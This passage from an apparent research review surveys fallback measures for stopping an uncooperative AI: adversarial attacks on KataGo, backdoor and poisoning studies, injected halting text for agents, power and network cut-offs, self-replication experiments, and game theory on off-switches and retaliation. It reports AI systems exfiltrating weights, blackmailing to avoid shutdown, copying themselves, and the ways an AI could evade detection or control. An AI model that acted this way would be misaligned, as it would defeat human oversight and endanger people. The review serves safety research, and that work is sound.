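In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and then looks ahead to check them. The more positions it examines per move, the better it plays, and at 4,096 positions it is already much stronger than any human. The researchers trained a program, the *adversary*, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy's network on any position but had no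 access to its weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games early while behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without look-ahead, but one added rule stopped the trick completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

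The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the tactic from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones. By comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received two free stones and a time advantage for an official match with KataGo in 2026.

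This supports the idea of a fallback, because people who know the right weakness can beat a system far better than they are. It is less clear how long such a weakness lasts once the other side has seen it.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary more practice against the retrained program, and it won 47 percent of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move.

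*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for longer and covered more positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program with a different type of network, in case the old type was causing the weakness. New adversaries beat all three.

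| Target | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
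| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row pairs a target with an adversary that had practised against it or a close relative. Old attacks did much worse. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries and lost only to new ones. Some attacks also failed when the target looked further ahead. One new adversary won 81 percent of games when the target examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096.

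During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. An AI that survived an attack might therefore fix the weakness with much less computing power than people had used to find it, if it could retrain itself or had help.

These experiments are more than two years old, and the defences have improved since. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues reported that a network combining two designs cut the original adversary's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. But they tested small networks trained on human games, started every game from a position that already contained a ring, and did not train a new adversary. Given what happened to the earlier defences, the lower figure is weak evidence of how the network would fare against a newly trained adversary.

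In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for examples to cover them all.

Both Go teams suggested that programs might become more robust by training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. The method helped, but an opponent trained to exploit the resulting AI players eventually beat each of them more than half the time. Human testers also beat them fairly consistently with some simple tactics. The AI players were not superhuman, so the result only partly supports the Go findings.

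### Why skill did not remove the weakness

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it excels in the positions that two strong, similar players reach, but such players rarely build rings. Wu explains that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups of stones and fail when a group loops back on itself. People can usually grasp the exception after a few examples, but the network seems to need far more.

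Self-play can also spread mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), which studies the training method that KataGo builds on, notes that the network learns from targets generated by its own play, so early errors can distort everything that follows. It concludes that a program can be superhuman without playing perfectly. A win rate measures a program's average performance against the opponents it meets, but an adversary looks for the worst case, which need not improve as the average does.

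The adversary found the worst case because it could play against the same copy of KataGo any number of times. KataGo did not learn between games, so it could repeat a mistake, and the adversary could learn what caused it. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks learned against one saved version often failed against versions from much earlier or later in training.

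An AI's developer could probably do something similar, since it has the weights and could practise on an isolated copy. The copy would have to match the deployed system closely, including any notes or memory the system had gathered. If the AI had changed its own weights since escaping, the copy might no longer be close enough. The developer would also have to hide the practice runs from the deployed AI, which might have access to the same computers.

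### Responses installed by training

Instead of searching for a weakness, a developer could install one by training the model to respond to a trigger.

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to give harmful responses of this kind, then tried to remove those responses. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the responses could survive standard safety training, including training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, that training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

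Hubinger and colleagues studied this persistence as a danger, but a developer could use it for a shutdown measure. Their result is now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's. It also shows only that the behaviour survived training that did not target the trigger. An AI that suspected a trigger could search for it or retrain a copy of itself, and some models can already tell that they have a conditional behaviour.

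Installing a backdoor can take very little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reports training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The researchers added to the training text a few documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text.

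A model that produces only gibberish cannot do much, so this response resembles what a shutdown measure would need. But the experiment did not test whether the response survives safety training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the effect. How quickly it weakened varied with how the researchers had mixed the data, and they could not explain why. Even the largest model was small by current standards.

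The low number matters more to outsiders than to a developer, who controls all of its training data and could include thousands of documents. Outsiders can publish text on the web and hope that a company collects it, so a company might find that its model responds to a trigger the company never installed.

### Text that halts an agent

AI agents read web pages, files and messages as they work, and text in any of these can redirect them. Criminals use such text to turn agents against their users. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) asked whether defenders could use it to stop a harmful agent. In a revised version, they tested agents running on models including Grok-4.3 and GPT-5.2, which are several versions behind the current ones.

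The agents had 550 harmful tasks to carry out on imitation websites, such as collecting personal data or looking for security holes. The researchers placed a text on the second page that each agent visited. They counted a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it read the text, before doing anything harmful, and they left out runs in which the agent had already refused the task:

halting rate = runs stopped on first reading ÷ (all runs − runs the agent refused by itself)

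Of the four texts tested, AutoGuard had the highest average halting rate, at 47.1 percent. The rate was 46.3 percent for a plain command, 22.6 percent for a legal warning, and 3.7 percent for the fourth text.

Results varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard stopped 98 percent of agents that ran on Grok-4.3 and could see images of the pages. The four texts stopped an average of 46 percent of agents that ran on GPT-5.2, but only 9 percent of those that ran on Google's open model Gemma 4. The researchers ran each combination once, so small differences between texts or models may be due to chance.

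Some agents were instructed in advance to ignore any text that told them to halt. Against these agents, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4 percent and the plain command's fell to 7.7 percent. This was a weak form of adaptation, because the agents had never seen the texts or been trained against them. KataGo's near-immunity to the original adversary suggests that training could lower the rates further.

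The researchers also tested a model with its safety training removed. AutoGuard still stopped it in 39 percent of runs, but the legal warning stopped it in only 0.16 percent. The warning seems to depend on the agent's willingness to follow rules, and an AI that had stopped cooperating might not follow them.

All of these agents were following harmful orders from a human, and none had a reason of its own to keep running. Lee and colleagues describe two other defences, Mantis (2024) against AI hackers and WebCloak (2026) against AI programs that copy websites. Both are designed to disrupt an agent rather than halt it, so they provide little evidence about shutdown.

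### From one failure to a fallback

To serve as a fallback, an input first has to reach the model. Lee and colleagues made sure that their text did, so their figures are upper limits:

chance of stopping an agent = chance that it reads the text × chance that it stops after reading

If only half the agents read AutoGuard's text, for example, its average rate would fall from 47 to about 24 percent. An uncooperative AI could lower the rate further by having another model screen its inputs or by refusing outside messages. We can't use the Go results to estimate this effect, because a Go program has to take the board as input.

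The input also has to work on whatever version of the AI is running by then. Without further training, the adversary that had learned to beat KataGo won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine used a version of the tactic to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, probably because a person can adapt the idea to a different opponent. People may therefore still be able to exploit a broad weakness after an exact input stops working. But they would need time to adapt the attack, and in an emergency the AI might notice their early attempts.

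Even a successful input may stop very little. KataGo starts the next game at full strength after losing a ring of stones, and a model that has written gibberish in one conversation can work normally in another. An agent that halts on a web page ends one run, and its operator, or another agent, can start a new one. Stopping many copies is harder. If each copy stops with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* copies stop is *p*ⁿ. At the best rate that Lee and colleagues measured, 98.11 percent, the chance of stopping all of 100 copies would be only about 15 percent. Identical copies would probably tend to fail together, which would improve the odds, but copies with different tasks and histories would not be identical. Such an input might be more useful for gaining a few minutes to cut off the machines.

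An input that stops an uncooperative AI would probably stop a well-behaved one too. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks. The agents completed 79 percent of them when the pages contained no halting text, 22 percent with AutoGuard, and less than 1 percent with the plain command. The researchers conclude that the method "stops whatever agent reads it". That would be acceptable in an emergency if people wanted every copy to stop, but not if they were relying on other agents to help them respond.

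It also makes the input valuable to criminals and rival companies, who could use it to shut down services that people depend on. They might not need to steal it, because anyone with access to the same model could look for it the same way. After Wang and colleagues published the ring tactic, other players used it to beat several of the top Go programs.

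## Legal and engineering studies: cutting off power, chips and networks

Resource denial does not require a weakness in the model. An AI stops when its chips lose power, however capable it is, so people often treat cutting the electricity as the last resort that is sure to work. Legal and technical studies from 2025 and 2026 examine who could cut the power, how quickly, and what else would stop along with the AI.

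### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) list the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation. Disconnection from the power grid comes last because it is the least precise and most costly measure.

| Step | Measure | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
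| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
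| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the landlord of the data centre | Many private companies have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside the United States |

OpenAI needed only the first three steps in July 2026. The last three depend on companies that may have no dealings with the developer.

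People would consider cutting grid power only if the earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways those steps could fail. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to. The AI might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or the people responsible might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control.

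A capable AI could cause all four failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false monitoring data. Colgan and colleagues describe the combination as the situation an adversarial system would try to create. Multiplying the four small probabilities, as if the failures were independent, would therefore underestimate the chance of all four happening together.

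### When cutting the power would make sense

The white paper's main scenario falls between a minor incident, in which somebody can stop the software, and a threat to civilisation, in which officials might ignore the law.

In the scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

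This is a favourable case for cutting the power, because the agent runs on hardware that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that could set themselves up elsewhere faster than people could detect them and issue an order, and think cutting the power is unlikely to work against those. This exclusion removes much of the difficulty. An agent with access to hundreds of organisations could try to copy itself to any of them, although few hospitals own the chips to run a leading model.

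### Why the power might stay on

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail even in this favourable case. In one, the authorities cannot find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

Backup power would also make it harder to stop an AI by disconnecting its data centre from the grid. Data centres have generators and batteries for grid faults, and in two recent events these kept them running after they lost grid power. The law firm Holland & Hart's *Personal power plants on site generation for data centers* describes how voltage fluctuations caused 60 data centres near Washington to switch abruptly to on-site power in the summer of 2024. To stop the AI, someone would also have to stop the generators or wait for the fuel to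 run out. The data centre's operator could stop the generators at once, but an operator willing to help could shut down the machines directly. Grid disconnection is therefore least effective when the operator refuses to help, which is when people would most need it.

The law is a third obstacle. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that US grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. The people who drafted them did not foresee that autonomous activity in a data center could endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the AI could use the delay to copy itself.

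The US government can act quickly on large electricity users to protect the grid. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports on an October 2026 order that lets a power distributor direct these customers to switch to their backup supplies if needed. But a data centre running on backup power continues computing.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". They also object that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI, with too little detail on how to carry out the decision. For example, some American legislators have proposed a kill switch, but according to the German broadcaster DW, the AI company itself would disable or throttle technical processes rather than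 use a physical switch.

These conclusions apply to American law and to companies that will not cooperate. A willing operator could cut the power to its own machines without asking a court, and legislators could create a faster procedure, but neither would help with machines abroad.

### Narrow and broad cut-offs

A shutdown that reaches every copy may also stop systems that people need. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology distinguish interventions with narrow effects, such as blocking a single internet address, from those with broad effects, such as severing the connections between many networks.

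The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may be able to stop the misuse by blocking the criminal's address or access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing might require several broad measures at once, and more coordination. Before giving an order, the authorities need to know where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. They also need a way to check afterwards that the measure worked.

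A narrow intervention requires accurate information about where the AI is running, which is hard to obtain if the AI hides. A broad intervention can succeed with less. Switching off a whole building stops every copy in it, including copies nobody had listed, but it also stops the other tenants' systems. If a tenant were a hospital, the authorities might hesitate, which would give the AI more time.

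### Options with global reach

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse situation than the Brown scenario. The AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global shutdown "almost impossible", examines three measures the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

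The first is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, meant to damage electronics on the ground. Its effect on computers is highly uncertain because buildings and protective devices would weaken it, and nobody could measure by how much without setting off such a pulse. It could also cripple the power and communications people would need to fight the AI, which might survive on shielded machines or return from backups. Unless the United States had convincingly explained its intentions, the explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be workable. If people knew where the AI was running, cutting power to a data centre or a region would probably be better.

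The second option is to shut down the internet. This would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but the internet has few central points from which anyone could shut it down. The United States would have to control many organisations at once, including foreign ones, and a capable AI might find other ways to send messages. A shutdown would also harm finance, public safety and much else. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

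The third option is specialised AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the capacity that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options and less destructive, but highly speculative. A hunter weak enough for people to control might lose to a rogue AI without the same limits, while a stronger one might itself become a threat. The hunter would have one clear advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find.

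Ideally, digital vermin would contain a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but Vermeer points out that the rogue AI could discover the switch and use it to disable them.

The paper is a preliminary, single-author analysis with no experiments. Its conclusion that none of the options is reliable still seems sound, because each depends on several demanding assumptions all being true. Vermeer therefore recommends coordinating responses with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one.

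### What secrecy would add

Secrecy would add little to a large cut-off. Forced disconnection from the network might involve carriers, exchanges, a landlord, lawyers, a judge and the technicians who do the work. A court could keep its order confidential, but they would all still have to know about it. If 20 people know the plan and each independently has a 2 percent chance of accidentally revealing it where the AI could see it, the plan stays secret with probability 0.98²⁰, or about two in three.

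The cut-off is visible immediately. Equipment in a data centre records the loss of grid power, and copies elsewhere can notice that others have stopped answering. Secrecy can hide at most the preparations and the date. This is valuable if the machines stop within seconds, but much less so if generators keep them running for hours after the AI notices that something is wrong. Secrecy about the electromagnetic pulse could be disastrous, because only communicating with other nuclear powers in advance could reassure them.

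Throttling is easier to hide. An operator could slow the AI's chips or network connection, and the AI might well mistake this for congestion or a failing component. Only a few people would need to know. OpenAI's agents made a similar mistake when they blamed a memory shortage for resets that had another cause.

But throttling only slows an AI, so at half speed it would still finish an hour's work in two hours. Severe throttling would be harder to mistake for a fault, much as breaking too many centrifuges at once would have exposed Stuxnet. Software like Google's might also treat the slow machines as faulty and send the AI's work to faster ones.

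Throttling might still help as a first step before an open shutdown. If sending a full set of weights to another site took 40 minutes, cutting the network speed to a tenth would extend that to nearly seven hours. People could use the extra time to find and block the destination, provided the AI had not already sent a copy.

### The arithmetic of many copies

A measure that works well on one copy can still be almost useless against a thousand. If people have a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 1,000 copies, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them all is:

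0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

That is about one chance in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. A 99 percent chance of stopping all of them would require a measure that failed on only about one copy in 100,000.

In a real data centre, a thousand copies of an AI may share one building, one power supply and one account, so they are not independent. If the operator cuts the building's power, all the copies stop, unless the backup generators start and keep them all running. A 99 percent chance of shutting down the building is therefore a 99 percent chance of stopping every copy in it. Sharing a resource makes copies much easier to stop together, provided that people can cut it off.

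Copies elsewhere change the result. Suppose that 999 copies run in the building and one runs on a stranger's machine, which people have a 20 percent chance of finding and stopping. If the two efforts are independent, the chance of complete success is:

0.99 × 0.20 ≈ 0.20

Making the switch in the building perfect would raise the chance of stopping the AI by only a fifth of a percentage point, while doubling the chance of finding the last copy would raise it from about 20 percent to about 40 percent. Finding or preventing outside copies would therefore help far more than further improving a switch that already works.

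A surviving copy of an AI matters less if it lacks the model it needs to run. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes agents that consist of a few small text files and rely on a language model that someone else runs. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the files, which is far easier than moving the weights of a leading model. But all its copies may depend on the same provider, which could stop them all by refusing service. They would survive only if they could switch to another provider or to a model with published weights.

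An unlisted copy may also run inside the developer's own data centre. In May 2026 METR reported on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use their unreleased models. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary, METR concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside these companies. Closing a known account would not stop such a deployment, but cutting all power to the building would.

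### Whether models can copy themselves

All of this depends on whether an AI can get a working copy of itself onto machines its operators do not control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica, including the weights and supporting software, without human supervision. Current models can do this under favourable conditions, and they have improved quickly.

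In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research told models to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 percent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0 percent for GPT-5 to 33 percent for GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model that anyone can download and that runs on a single data-centre chip, also reached 33 percent.

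These rates leave out the runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate across all runs was only 15 percent. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of a Qwen model because they had no access to their own. Their results therefore measure skill at copying a model. To copy itself, a leading model would still have to get its own weights out of its developer's systems.

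The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one trial, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers then ended the trial, so it does not show how long the copies would have lasted if people had tried to remove them.

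A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one working copy, on average, before someone stops it:

attempts per copy × success rate per attempt > 1

When Air and colleagues had copies of a larger Qwen model attack further servers, the success rate fell from 19 percent to 9 and then 6 percent. At 6 percent, each copy would need about 17 attempts to succeed. If each attempt took an hour, 17 would take less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

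This calculation assumes that each copy can find 17 suitable machines. Each test server had one simple weakness and no other defences, and the models were told which server to attack. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also pointed out that the weaknesses were placed deliberately. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and have powerful enough chips.

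Anthropic's researchers asked whether an AI would need such chips at all. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a small model got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also tested spreading on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The larger GLM-5.2 put a working model on all eight in four of five trials, and on seven in the other, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Smaller models could complete many steps but not all of them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

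*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that later copies could benefit from the experience of earlier ones. Small models succeeded at setting up a new copy 45 percent of the time in the first generation, and the rate rose to as much as 84 percent when they left notes for their successors.

Gregory Kurtzer, who heads the software company CIQ, objected that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. This is a fair objection to claims about how soon such an AI could spread in the real world, but it is weaker against the claim that an AI which had already spread this way would be hard to switch off.

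Such an AI would be slow, however. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about 55 dollars each, and it produced 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. According to 华尔街见闻, they estimate that a network of two million infected devices, the size of a real criminal network at its peak, could run about 133,000 copies. The combined computing power of those copies would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Google serves its models on millions of chips.

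The most capable models are therefore still the easiest to cut off. Nolan writes that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. A leading model could try to get around this by renting data-centre capacity under a false name, or by leaving a smaller, less capable model to continue its work.

There is less evidence that models would copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues that gave Claude 3 Opus the opportunity to copy its own weights out of its developer's control. It did so in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents saying it would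 be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent otherwise. The model is now very old and the documents were fictional, but the difference suggests that a model's behaviour in ordinary use may be a poor guide to how it would behave after learning of plans to change it or switch it off.

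## Theory and history: would an AI retaliate?

The last premise behind a covert fallback is that a failed attempt does not leave people worse off than before. That depends on what the AI does if it discovers such a plan or suspects one exists.

An AI could respond to an actual or expected attack in at least four ways. It could harm people after the attack. For example, an agent that books cargo could cancel shipments of medicine. It could harm people first to prevent an attack it expects. It could conceal its abilities or intentions so that nobody sees a reason to attack. Or it could stop believing what people tell it and stay distrustful long after the incident. The first two responses are *retaliation*. Concealment and distrust do no immediate damage, but they make the next emergency harder to handle.

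An AI can do harm after an attack only if a copy of it survives, so a shutdown that reaches every copy prevents that harm. But an AI can act pre-emptively if it merely expects an attack, and it may be wrong. Systems that nobody attacked can also lose trust in their developers. For example, if later models are trained on reports of the sabotage, they may doubt their developers' assurances.

An AI that cares only about its goal gains from harming people only if this stops them from trying again to stop it, or gets it something it needs. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, for example, models made threats to avoid being shut down, not to punish anyone. Pre-emption and concealment therefore seem more likely than revenge, and game theory offers some ways to work out when an AI would benefit from each.

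### When an AI would leave its off-switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or presses the off-switch. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but is unsure whether the action is good.

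Suppose the action is worth either +1 or −2 to the human, with equal chance, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows which value is correct and the robot does not. The robot's choices are then worth, on average:

- act at once: ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5
- switch itself off: 0
- defer: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = +0.5

The robot does best by deferring, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. It has no reason to disable the switch, since the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

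This result depends on the robot being unsure of the action's value. If the robot knew that the action was worth +1, it would gain nothing by waiting, and if there were even a small chance that the human would stop it by mistake, it would do better to act at once.

Whether the robot should defer also depends on the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.5 − 1.5*e*. Once *e* exceeds one in three, the robot does better to switch itself off, which is harmless. A more confident robot is more dangerous. If it thinks the action has a 90 percent chance of being good, acting at once is worth 0.7 and deferring is worth 0.9 − 1.1*e*, so it will bypass a human who errs more than about 18 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler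 switch it off.

For an uncooperative AI, the assumption about goals matters most. Suppose the robot has its own purpose and gets +1 whenever it acts, regardless of the effect on the human. Acting at once is worth 1 to the robot, while deferring is worth 0.5 because the human stops it half the time. The robot no longer has a reason to find out what the human wants, even though it may still be unsure.

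Later work has questioned other parts of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, and extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who see only part of the situation, which is closer to the position of people supervising an AI that works faster than they can follow.

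Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what is good. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Designers also cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of what people want to be useful.

The game also shows a drawback of disguising sabotage as an accident. The robot defers because a person who presses the switch probably has a good reason. If a coin toss decided instead whether the robot was allowed to act, deferring would be worth −0.25 in the first example, which is worse than switching itself off. A shutdown disguised as a power fault would seem just as random to the AI, so even a cooperative AI would learn nothing from it about what people wanted, and would have reason to protect itself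 against another fault.

### When both sides have reason to attack

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein begin with an AI whose goals conflict with people's. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat humanity and AI as single players who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. In each cell, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's:

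| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

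Only the order of the numbers matters, and it reflects four assumptions: an attacker can gain the other side's resources, attacks involve losses, attacking is better than being attacked, and two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein add that a temporary success invites a counterattack, so each side has reason to make its attack permanent. A hidden measure that halts an AI for a few hours is a temporary success, unless people use the time to disable it permanently.

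Strictly speaking, neither side in this table attacks out of fear, because attacking pays even against an opponent who is certain to stay peaceful. Fear becomes decisive if conquest is worth less than peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this alternative, known as an *assurance game*. Suppose that a one-sided attack yields 2,000 instead of 5,000. Each side now prefers peace if the other is peaceful, but still prefers to fight if the other attacks. If one side believes that the other will attack with probability *q*, its choices are worth:

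- attack: 1,000*q* + 2,000(1 − *q*)
- ignore: 3,000(1 − *q*)

Attacking is better once *q*, the probability that the other side attacks, exceeds one half. Two sides that both prefer peace can therefore end up fighting because each thinks the other will probably attack. An AI might even expect an attack only because it thinks people fear it.

If the AI discovered a hidden shutdown measure, it would raise its estimate of *q*. In the assurance game, that could be enough to make it attack, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would attack anyway. Whether a fallback provokes the AI therefore depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve.

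### Threats, promises and trade

In the prisoner's dilemma, threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it. The AI already expects people to switch it off if they can, so it has nothing more to lose by misbehaving.

A promise not to delete AIs or change their goals is also fragile. Salib and Goldstein suppose people keep this promise but still make the AI work for them. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people will accept this only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving the AI alone. If there is 5,000 to divide, a split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people satisfies both, but if there is only 3,999, no split does, even though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The AI might also doubt that people would go on keeping a promise that requires them to give something up every day.

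Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. They expect many small trades to make peace more valuable than conquest, because each trade benefits both sides and a war would end the trading. They doubt that a contract not to fight would work, since the loser of a war would be in no position to sue.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, objects that trade restrains an AI only while it gains enough from trading. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people will agree to leave them as well off as before AI existed only if:

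share of resources people need < share of output the AI would lose without people + share it would lose in a conflict

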